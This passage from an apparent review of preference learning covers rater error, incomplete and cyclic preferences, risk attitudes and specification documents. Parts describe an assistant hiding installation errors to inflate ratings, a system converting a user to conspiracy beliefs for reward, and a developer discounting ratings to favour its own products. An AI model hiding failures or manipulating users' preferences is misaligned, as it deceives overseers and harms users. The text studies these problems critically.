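Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In 2023 they tested this on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without labels showing the reward model which was which. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Their most successful version, which used the low end of each answer's range, did so on 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something is missing from the data, but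 they still have to find out whether the cause is a conflict of values or a mistake.

### What raters cannot see

A careful rater can also be wrong because she saw only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the rater sees no error, she can't tell whether the assistant never tried the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

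Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 to the rater, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair. When she sees no message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values a silent log at 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 6, or −0.6. The reward model learns to score hiding a failure 4.4 higher than showing it, although hiding it is really 1 worse for her.

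In general, the system learns to maximise

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

where s is what really happened, o(s) is what the rater saw, B is what she believes happened and G is the true value. Lang and colleagues prove that if training on this produces a policy that isn't truly the best one, the policy shows at least one of two faults. It may make the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may pay a real cost to stop her underestimating them, which they call overjustification. An assistant that fills the log with needless detail to look thorough would be an example of the second.

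The proof assumes that the rater's choices follow the Boltzmann rule given her beliefs, so better judgement wouldn't prevent the problem. More ratings wouldn't prevent it either, since other raters who read the same log tend to make the same mistake.

If the designer knows the rater's beliefs, the designer can sometimes infer the rater's values from her ratings. In the example, suppose other comparisons show that the rater values an untouched computer at 0. If she values a silent log at −0.6 and believes there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, she must value a hidden failure at −6. But if she never suspects that the assistant hides failures, her ratings of silent logs contain no information about how she values hidden failures. Lang and colleagues show that in such cases the remaining uncertainty can be large enough to allow any amount of regret. The designer would have to show the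 rater more of what happened.

### Choices or instructions

A user can also tell an AI system directly what she wants. In the 2024 talk *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Kirk distinguishes conflicts between people from conflicts within one person, whose stated preferences often differ from those her choices reveal. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether stated or revealed preferences better help an AI predict what someone will choose.

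Ellis and Huang had 267 subjects each make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. While looking at those choices, the subjects then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's earlier choices and another copy the same subject's instructions, and had each copy predict the new choices.

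| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description of her choices written by Claude | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Choices did better than instructions by a statistically reliable margin, but the difference was less than half a question in 13. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. Claude's description did about as well as the choices, so words can convey these preferences, but the subjects struggled to find the right words.

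Subjects varied widely around the average. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. For subjects whose answers never showed an Allais-type pattern, the two were about equally accurate. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

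The experiment counts a prediction as correct whenever it matches what the subject did next. A subject might leave an Allais-type pattern out of her instructions because she can't describe it, or because she wouldn't endorse it. An AI that reproduces the pattern from her choices predicts her behaviour better in both cases, but it clearly serves her better only when she left the pattern out because she couldn't describe it.

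Letting people choose which source to use didn't solve the problem. When one source was better for a participant, they chose it 56% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. If an AI has both sources and they conflict, its developer's training may determine which one it follows. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

Ellis and Huang note that lotteries are a fairly simple case, and that it may be unclear what someone truly prefers when present bias makes her say one thing and do another, as with the diner and her dessert.

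### Which rating errors average away

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. A rater's error is the value she sees in an answer when she compares it, minus the answer's average value across all ratings. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution has an ordinary shape such as a bell curve, the reward model will rank the answers by their average value.

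Slips and passing moods meet this condition if they affect every kind of answer equally. A habit of picking the first answer meets it once developers randomise the order. Even differences in taste can cancel out if they vary independently and by the same amount for every answer.

Averaging ratings doesn't remove a liking for flattery or length that raters share, because it raises the average. Answers that are hard to check break the condition that ratings vary in the same way for every answer, because raters make larger errors about them. Information about something like the Pell Grant also breaks it, because it matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. When the system hides part of what it did, raters all err in the same direction.

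Averaging ratings preserves the order of the answers but not the size of the differences between them. If raters judge tone carefully but guess at random about medical facts, the reward model will give tone too much weight relative to accuracy.

Developers can measure this kind of carelessness by asking raters to judge the same pair twice. Repeated pairs won't expose a bias towards flattery, since a rater who prefers the flattering answer will probably prefer it again. To find that bias, developers need some pairs for which they already know the better answer.

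## Deviations that may be part of what people value

For some choices, there is no better answer to check a person's judgement against. A person may have no preference between two options, or her preferences may run in a circle, give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, or change over the years. The idealised model excludes all of these, but a designer who corrects them may remove something the person values.

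### Options that people cannot rank

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a harder example of a preferential gap than the diner's Sunday dinner with her mother. Someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good in such different ways that neither is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed the small-improvement argument to show that such options are not equally good. The diner prefers 310 dollars to 300, so if the dinner and 300 dollars were equally good, she would also prefer 310 dollars to the dinner, but she doesn't.

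A sceptic can reply that the diner does have a price and just hasn't discovered it. Chang answers with simpler cases, such as a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither better. She may still have no preference when offered a slightly more fragrant coffee, and since she has tasted all the drinks, it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. John Broome explains the same cases by the vagueness of "better than", which, like "bald", has no sharp boundary. The designer needs to know whether the sceptic is right. If the diner has an undiscovered price, the assistant should help her find it, but if she has none, more questions may only push her into making one up.

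Chang thinks that people can settle these choices by committing to one option. An assistant that has already decided how to weigh the options takes away their chance to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that are programmed to treat particular careers as best, and so steer people who have not yet formed a preference towards them.

The case for filling the gap is that it seems to leave her open to exploitation. Suppose the diner has 310 dollars and someone offers her the dinner in exchange. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. Someone then offers her 300 dollars for the dinner, and she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with 300 dollars when she could have kept 310. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used a money pump of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He then relied on completeness in his arguments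 for transitivity, continuity and independence, so those axioms lose some of their support if this argument fails.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it fails. They cite Elliott Thornley, who pointed out that the diner is safe if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down. She must refuse 300 dollars once she has given up 310. Sami Petersen later formalised this rule and proved that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

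The rule makes her choices depend on the past. If two people about to have dinner with their mothers are each offered 300 dollars, only the one who has already turned down 310 has to refuse. Gustafsson holds that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the rule's success as a reason to doubt this. An assistant can easily keep a record of what the diner has turned down, but its designer has to decide how long a refusal counts. If refusing 310 dollars once counted for every later Sunday, the assistant would have set a minimum price for all of those dinners.

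Even a person with complete preferences may be unable to maximise expected utility. Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that, for many utility functions, finding choices that satisfy the axioms takes an impractical amount of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources.

One way to represent a gap is to give an option a range of values. Suppose the diner would certainly refuse less than 200 dollars for the dinner and certainly accept more than 5,000. If the assistant gives the dinner a range from 200 to 5,000 and treats an option as better only when its lowest value exceeds the other's highest, it gets the offers of 300 and 310 dollars right. But it can't rank the dinner with a free dessert above the same dinner without one, because their ranges overlap.

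Another way is to score each option separately for company, food and money, and to treat one option as better than another only if it scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. This ranks the free dessert correctly, but no sum of money could outweigh the dinner. The designer can fix both problems by combining the two methods, so that the assistant converts company into dollars at every rate from 200 to 5,000 and treats an option as better only if it is worth more at every rate.

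Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages: evaluate the options by each value separately, combine the values where the person is willing to, and then decide. The last stage still needs a rule for cases where values conflict and the person won't combine them. If someone won't weigh a dinner against money, an assistant that always takes the money will behave exactly as if she valued the dinner less. It could instead ask her or keep her existing plan, although keeping the plan favours whatever she happened to plan first.

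### Choices that go round in a circle

A cycle of preferences can arise without any confusion. Suppose the car buyer considers one feature each time she compares two cars, and that speed, looks and safety come up equally often.

| Feature in mind | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | B | A | C |
| Looks | A | C | B |
| Safety | C | B | A |

B beats A on speed and safety, C beats B on looks and safety, and A beats C on speed and looks. Each car therefore wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two-thirds with the other, so the Bradley-Terry rule again gives all three the same score.

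Training on equal scores does not change a language model. If the model recommended A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each before training, it will still do so afterwards. The buyer would prefer B to the model's recommendation 62% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3).

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the cycle, which they called Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of scoring each answer separately, developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then look for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

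$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For the three cars, this policy recommends each a third of the time, whatever the model did before. (In practice, developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model, which pulls the mixture back towards it.)

The methods disagree more sharply when the cycle is uneven. Suppose B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 60% and A beats C 60%. B has the best overall record because it beats A so often, so the Bradley-Terry rule scores it about 0.42 above C. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, training would produce a model that recommends B 98% of the time, although the buyer prefers C to B. The Nash policy recommends C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, a mixture that no single car beats more than half the time.

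This is a good property for a system that answers many people or many questions. It helps a single buyer less, because she needs one car and a random recommendation doesn't tell her which feature should matter most. Like the Bradley-Terry score, the method also leaves out how strongly she feels about each comparison. The cycle is still useful because it shows that she cares about three features and hasn't decided how much weight to give each. An assistant that noticed this could ask her about it.

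### Imposing axioms that people accept

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, take the opposite view of cycles. They think people are fairly good at stating rational axioms but bad at following them. People who agree that preferences should be transitive still choose in cycles, especially when they have many options and the situation keeps changing. Rodemann and colleagues attribute this to limited comprehension. An AI that learned the cycle would copy the person's failure to keep track of her choices instead of serving her real interests.

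One proposal is for designers to agree on axioms before a system learns from anyone, partly for a statistical reason. Correcting systematic errors in preference data requires assumptions that the data can't supply, and under this proposal designers would state them openly.

A procedure that Christoph Jansen and colleagues published in 2022 assumes transitivity. After each answer, the system works out every preference that follows by transitivity and never asks about those pairs, so the result can't contain a cycle. Ten dishes make 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen questions could be enough to rank them all.

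When the procedure meets the car buyer, however, its result depends on which two questions it asks:

| Her two answers | Pair the system fills in | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| B over A, C over B | C over A | C, B, A |
| C over B, A over C | A over B | A, C, B |
| A over C, B over A | B over C | B, A, C |

Each order reverses the preference she would have stated on the third pair, and the system never detects this. She can agree that her preferences should be transitive without agreeing to any of these orders. An assistant could ask about all three pairs, show her the cycle and let her decide what to change. This respects both the axiom and her view of how to satisfy it, though it takes more questions.

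Rodemann and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 that compared two ways of picking the next word in GPT-2 XL, a small language model released in 2019. One produced text statistically closer to human writing, while the other scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges found the second method's text more coherent 66% of the time and more fluent 59% of the time. So imitating human writing may not produce the text people want to read. But the experimenters relied on observed human judgements to show that the formula was the better guide, which suggests that designers also need such judgements to choose their axioms.

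The argument for imposing transitivity depends on people accepting it. Completeness and independence have weaker support, as the disputes over money pumps and Allais's gambles show.

### Extra weight on the worst case

A woman asks her assistant to book a restaurant for her mother's seventieth birthday. One restaurant is reliably worth 6 to her. A new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 3, an average of 6.5. She chooses the reliable one because she wants to protect the evening against a bad result. Expected utility theory can explain this only by changing the numbers, for instance by saying that the best meal is worth less than 10 to her.

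The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this leaves something out. People decide how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is. Buchak thinks that they may also decide how far a chance of something good makes up for a risk of something bad, and that rationality doesn't require them to settle this by taking the average. Her formula orders the outcomes from worst to best:

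$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r(p_k)\,(u_k - u_{k-1})$$

The person is sure of at least the worst outcome, u₁. She has a chance p_k of reaching level k or better, and the function r determines how much that chance counts. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, she gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. With r(p) = p^1.25, a chance of one half counts as 0.42, so the new restaurant is worth 3 + 0.42 × 7, or 5.9, and she books the reliable one.

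The same function produces both of the common answers to Allais's gambles, even if every dollar is worth the same to her:

| Option | Average payout in dollars | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 dollars for certain | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 33% chance of 2,500, 66% of 2,400, 1% of nothing | 2,409 | 2,395 |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 816 | 623 |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 825 | 625 |

No utility function can do this on its own. A designer can therefore record the diner's attitude to risk separately from how much she values each outcome.

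The case for removing her attitude to risk is stronger when choices repeat. If the assistant books dinner on 100 ordinary evenings and applies her risk function to each one separately, it always chooses the reliable restaurant, for a total of 600. Trying a different new restaurant each time would give her 650 on average, with only about a 7% chance of a total below 600. Her own risk function would favour the new restaurants if she considered all 100 dinners together. A specification therefore has to state whether the attitude applies to each decision or to a longer run. The run of ordinary dinners is no reason to override her choice for a birthday that happens once.

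Buchak also argues that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes can sometimes rationally refuse free evidence, a consequence of her view that some philosophers find hard to accept. An assistant with this attitude might decline to read a free restaurant review before booking.

Loss aversion differs from this attitude to risk because it depends on what a person already has, like the concert ticket that a man won't sell for 80 dollars. If giving up the ticket would hurt him more than getting it would have pleased him, the hurt is a real consequence that the designer has a reason to count. If he would forget about it within an hour, he has probably misjudged how he would feel. The effect of wording is easier to judge. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when doctors describe its results as survival rates than as death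 rates. The number of deaths is the same in both descriptions, so a preference that changes with the wording can't be about the number of deaths.

In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built loss aversion into the training of language models. They called their method KTO, after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people evaluate gains and losses. KTO doesn't need comparisons. People only mark each answer as good or bad, and the method assigns an answer the value

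$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

Developers train the model to increase v. Here r measures how much more likely the answer is now than under the starting model, z₀ is a reference point for that shift, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry rule. The full formula also has a parameter for the curve's steepness. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers make bad answers count for more than good ones.

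Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO performed as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, a widely used method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. This is evidence that the formula trains models well, but not that people value loss aversion. The gains and losses in the formula are changes in the probability of an answer, so a model trained with it need not be averse to losing tickets or money on a user's behalf. Developers would have to test the model's advice to find out whether it is. Developers can also set the two weights just to make up for having more good answers than bad ones.

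The curve's shape may have more effect on whose values the model learns. The curve is steepest at the reference point and almost flat far from it. If a rater marks an answer as good when it is 5 units below the reference point, her mark has only about a fortieth of the influence it would have at the reference point. This protects training from careless marks, but it could equally reduce the influence of a minority whose sincere judgements conflict with what the model has already learned.

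### Tastes that a system can change

A person's tastes may change because she has learned something, grown older or been influenced by an AI system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of an AI agent so that the person's reward function can change over time. In this model, R_θ is the reward function of a person in mental state θ, which includes anything that affects her judgements, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world.

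In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step or do nothing. Bob doesn't believe in them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state, which we can suppose scores 0. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, exposing him at every step yields −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

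Neither version of Bob's rewards is obviously the right one to use. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't support either side, because a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. An example is a man who hates exercise until a trainer talks him into it.

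They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. For Bob, who starts as a non-believer, these have the following results:

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His at each moment | Convert him, given three or more steps | Rewards changes that make him easier to please |
| His at the end | Convert him, even with a single step | Ignores what he wanted before |
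| His at the start | Leave him alone | Would keep someone who starts as a believer in that state |
| The ones he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving his judgement |
| His at each moment, if his tastes develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | May rule out nearly every action |
| His at the next step only | Leave him alone | Misses costs that arrive later |
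| The version the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | The designer has to choose it |
| Every version he could reach, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues think developers already use some of these objectives without having chosen them. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the first. Ordinary RLHF resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

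A system that follows a person's initial judgement can still have an incentive to change her, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it, and he would hate it if he did. A system that follows his initial judgement will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores every step at −10.

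Planning over a shorter period prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. Suppose the diner usually rates her dinners at 4. If the assistant served her ten dinners of greasy noodles that she rates at 1, she would come to rate them at 6. Those ten dinners would lose 30 points and each later dinner would gain 2, so an assistant maximising her total rating would make the change only if it planned more than 25 dinners ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for one-way changes. If a person would give higher average scores after a change than she ever could without it, a system that maximises her scores at each moment will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead. But a recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust it loses later.

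Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using incomplete preferences to remove an assistant's incentive to influence what people ask for. Suppose an assistant scores 5 for ordering a dinner and 2 for booking a dentist. If it adds up its scores over the day, it gains by persuading the user to ask for dinners instead of dentist's appointments. They propose that it compare two plans only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would then have a preferential gap between a day when she asks for a dentist's appointment and a day when she doesn't, and no reason to steer her towards either. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale.

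This would remove one reason to steer her, but an assistant can also change people by accident or at their own request, so designers still need to know which changes to accept. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want systems to distinguish people who have reconsidered what matters from people whose values have drifted under pressure or manipulation. A preference ranking can't do this because it doesn't record reasons. The diner who gave up meat in June would have the same ranking whether she had read about farming or her assistant had stopped showing her meat dishes. The paper proposes models that record why people hold their values and how those values support each other, but describes this work as still mostly theoretical.

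Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose rules for how they may do so. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and she should still endorse the result at the end. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should also keep its influence within limits, which they define by comparing her expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

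$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{max}$$

Here d is a measure of distance, B is the total budget for influence and δ_max is the limit at any one step.

Bob's case shows why a designer would need several of these rules together. Once the system has converted him, he endorses what it did, so the test of later endorsement doesn't protect him. The rule about factual beliefs protects him if the theories are false. Derek has no false beliefs in Carroll's example, so only the rules about endorsement and influence could stop the system from pushing him into poetry.

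Kanwal and Tran's definition of the budget has some odd effects. Suppose an assistant causes a lasting increase of 1 point out of 10 in how much the diner likes vegetables. With weekly measurements, this uses 52 units of the budget in a year, while a craze that raises her liking by 5 points for two weeks uses only 10. They intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at each step, so it allows a sudden jump up to the limit and forbids a slow change that goes beyond it. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to make her love or hate vegetables could count as having no influence.

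A designer could repair these details, for instance by limiting how much the gap grows each week. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. A smoker who wants an assistant to help him stop wanting cigarettes is asking for a large and lasting change, which a strict budget would rule out.

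## How a specification should record the deviations it drops

Suppose the designer corrects for the diner's present bias. The diner orders dessert on 73% of evenings, and taken at face value, those choices make dessert worth +1 to her. The designer gives the next day's tiredness its full weight and enters −2 in the reward function instead. A year later, the diner complains that the assistant never suggests dessert. The engineer who now runs the system opens the reward function to find out why, and finds only −2, with no record of the correction.

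### What the number leaves out

The −2 could have at least three histories, and the engineer should respond differently to each:

| How the −2 came about | What the engineer should do about the complaint |
|---|---|
| The designer corrected for present bias | Ask whether the correction was justified |
| The diner ordered dessert on only 12% of evenings, and the designer copied her choices | Refit the function, because her tastes have changed |
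| The diner asked the assistant to hold firm whatever she said at nine | Leave the number alone until she cancels the request in the way she agreed to |

Her old orders, if anyone kept them, could rule out the second history, but they can't show whether a correction was justified. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same choices fit many combinations of planner and reward function. The designer must therefore have used an assumption of her own to choose among them, and the engineer needs to know what it was.

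The assistant has the same problem. The designer may have been thinking only of weeknights, but the function doesn't limit the −2 to weeknights, so the assistant also applies it on the diner's birthday.

A designer needs to write an entry for a deviation only when dropping it could push regret above the tolerance she has set.

### What alignment researchers leave unstated

Researchers seldom write such assumptions down. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on training AI systems with human feedback. They started with 576 papers, kept the 94 that dealt with values as a central topic, and had two people annotate each one. They report that:

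- 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values.
- 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values.
- 87% use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly.
- 91% don't say which group of people's values the system should follow.
- 53% treat values as fixed.

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. All four original works involve learning from people's preferences, so we would expect papers citing them to do the same. The annotators agreed 75% of the time about whether a paper defines value, but they would agree 67% of the time by chance if each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers. Their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed only 51% of the time about whether a paper treats values as fixed, so we can learn little from the figure for that question. The finding that most papers don't define value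 probably holds despite these problems, but we can't tell from the sample whether researchers have improved since 2024.

Recording a dropped deviation can take little effort, as one of the four original works shows. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

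Smart and colleagues also conclude that researchers come to mistake their idealised picture of human values for the values people actually have. Táíwò argues that false models do no harm as long as nobody reads them as descriptions, but that defence depends on people remembering which parts are false.

### Corrections that remove inconvenient answers

A record also protects the people whose answers a developer corrects. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for behavioural effects at all. They mention work on kidney allocation by Duncan McElfresh and colleagues, which found that people can become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences. A developer who treats this indecision as an error must assume that each person has a true ranking of the patients.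 Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such "true" values exist, and whether the correction might remove valuable information. For example, someone may hesitate because she thinks that nobody should rank those two patients, and her objection is lost if the system fills in her most likely answer.

Their last question is whether developers could abuse corrections to get rid of feedback they don't like. The method Horter and colleagues use to discount biased ratings would make this easy. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to recommend the company's own products, but 70 out of 100 raters prefer answers without the recommendations. With no correction, the reward model scores answers without recommendations 0.85 higher than answers with them. The company then decides that disliking recommendations is a form of status quo bias. Its judge model gives those 70 ratings a 0.6 probability of bias and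 the other 30 a 0.2 probability. With the settings from Horter's larger experiment, the reward model now scores answers with recommendations 5.9 higher than answers without them.

Whether or not the company believes its diagnosis, someone who inspects the finished reward model will see a strong preference for recommendations and no trace of the 70 raters. If the company had to publish which biases it corrects for and what share of the ratings each correction discounts, outsiders would at least know to ask why it had discounted 70%.

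Developers who combine many people's answers also choose a rule for combining them, and that choice isn't visible in the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options where three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from the same rankings. They want developers to choose such a rule openly, whereas ordinary reward-model training applies one implicitly.

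### Documents that developers already write

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A card lists the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and its performance for different groups of people and in different conditions. A card for the dinner assistant could warn that the designer had tested it only on weeknights. But the assistant's performance would be measured against a set of correct answers, and if those answers already contained the correction for present bias, the assistant would score well for reproducing it. The designer could mention the correction under data preparation or caveats, though nothing in the form would prompt her to.

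Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 for systems that keep changing after release, such as recommenders that learn from their users. Designers state what they want the system to optimise and why, how they measure it, which failures they know about, who is affected and how those people can seek a remedy. They also list the events that should trigger an update and keep a log of changes. This is the closest existing form to what the engineer needs, but it has no heading for how the designer thinks people choose or how she decides that a choice is a mistake. She could fill in every heading, with "long-term satisfaction" as the goal, without mentioning that she had overruled the diner's evening orders.

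AI companies also take positions on people's wishes in the documents they publish about how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two levels, while users can override many of the defaults below them. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level, where even the context of a request can override them. It also prints its commentary separately from the instructions, so readers can tell which passages are explanation.

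One of the rules happens to decide the dessert case. When two messages at the same level conflict, the model follows the later one. If the diner says at noon that she wants no dessert and then orders it at nine in the same conversation, the assistant should order it. The rule is sensible for most conversations, because people correct themselves. But a person with present bias tends to make her more impatient request later, so the rule favours that request. A reader looking for OpenAI's view of present bias would be unlikely to check this rule.

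In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". That rules out keeping someone online against her interests, but doesn't settle who decides what benefits her. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. But it calls the Spec an interface rather than an implementation, and deliberately leaves out training details. A rule for discounting some raters' answers could therefore shape a model without appearing in the Spec.

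Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is more explicit about momentary wishes. The company wants its model, Claude, to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", and accepts only reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". This is close to the meta-preference standard, but Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. At nine o'clock, Claude could presumably mention the next morning and then order the dessert. The constitution doesn't settle whether the diner's reflection at noon or at nine should count for more.

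Unlike OpenAI, which writes mainly for people, Anthropic writes mainly for Claude. It thinks that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. Anthropic worries that the model could conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, an assistant trained to discourage late desserts without being told why might learn to overrule people whenever it thinks it knows better. Anthropic presents this view of training as its current understanding, which could be wrong.

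Recording the reason for a rule also helps when the rule becomes obsolete, because a company can retire it safely only if somebody remembers why it was there. OpenAI's Spec once advised models to show their working on hard calculations. OpenAI says its newer models learn to do this without the advice, and its *Model Release Notes* report that an update on 18 August 2026 removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning training.

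Writing down the intended behaviour doesn't ensure that training produces it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Such tests can detect when a model departs from the document, but not when the document contains a bad decision or leaves out a correction.

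### Letting the system use the gaps

A note warning engineers that the designer considered only weeknights won't change the assistant's behaviour unless the designer gives the assistant a way to act on it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such method, inverse reward design, in 2017. The system treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, but as good evidence only in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

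Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w the weights she should have written, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The system assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w, \tilde M)}$$

where V_w(w̃, M̃) is how good, by the true weights, the behaviour is that w̃ produces in that environment. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but now the designer is the one making the noisy choice. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true weights are likely.

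Take the assistant whose reward function included taste but left out salt. The designer wrote the function for a restaurant where every dish was equally salty. Suppose the assistant thinks salt could deserve a weight of 0, 1 or 2. Curry is the best dish in the restaurant at all three weights, so the taste-only function would have worked equally well there whichever was true. It therefore tells the assistant nothing about salt. When the delivery service adds two more dishes, the possible values are:

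| Dish | If salt has weight 0 | If salt has weight 1 | If salt has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Noodles | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Fried chicken | 9 | 1 | −7 |

An assistant that takes the function literally orders the fried chicken. One that picks the dish with the best worst case orders the noodles, which are best for the diner because the true weight is 1. Choosing this way reduces regret from 5 to 0.

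Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that crossed a map. The designer had set rewards for grass and paths but hadn't thought about lava. When lava appeared on a new map, robots that followed the rewards exactly as written crossed it, while cautious robots using inverse reward design mostly went round it. These were small simulations. The method also needs two things that a reward function doesn't contain. The assistant has to be able to represent salt, or it can't be uncertain about it. It also has to know which environment the designer had in mind, which it could learn from a record of the tested conditions.

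An assistant can also be too cautious. If every dish at a new restaurant might contain something harmful, an assistant that always plans for the worst case will keep ordering the curry, so it needs some other way to find out what the diner wants.

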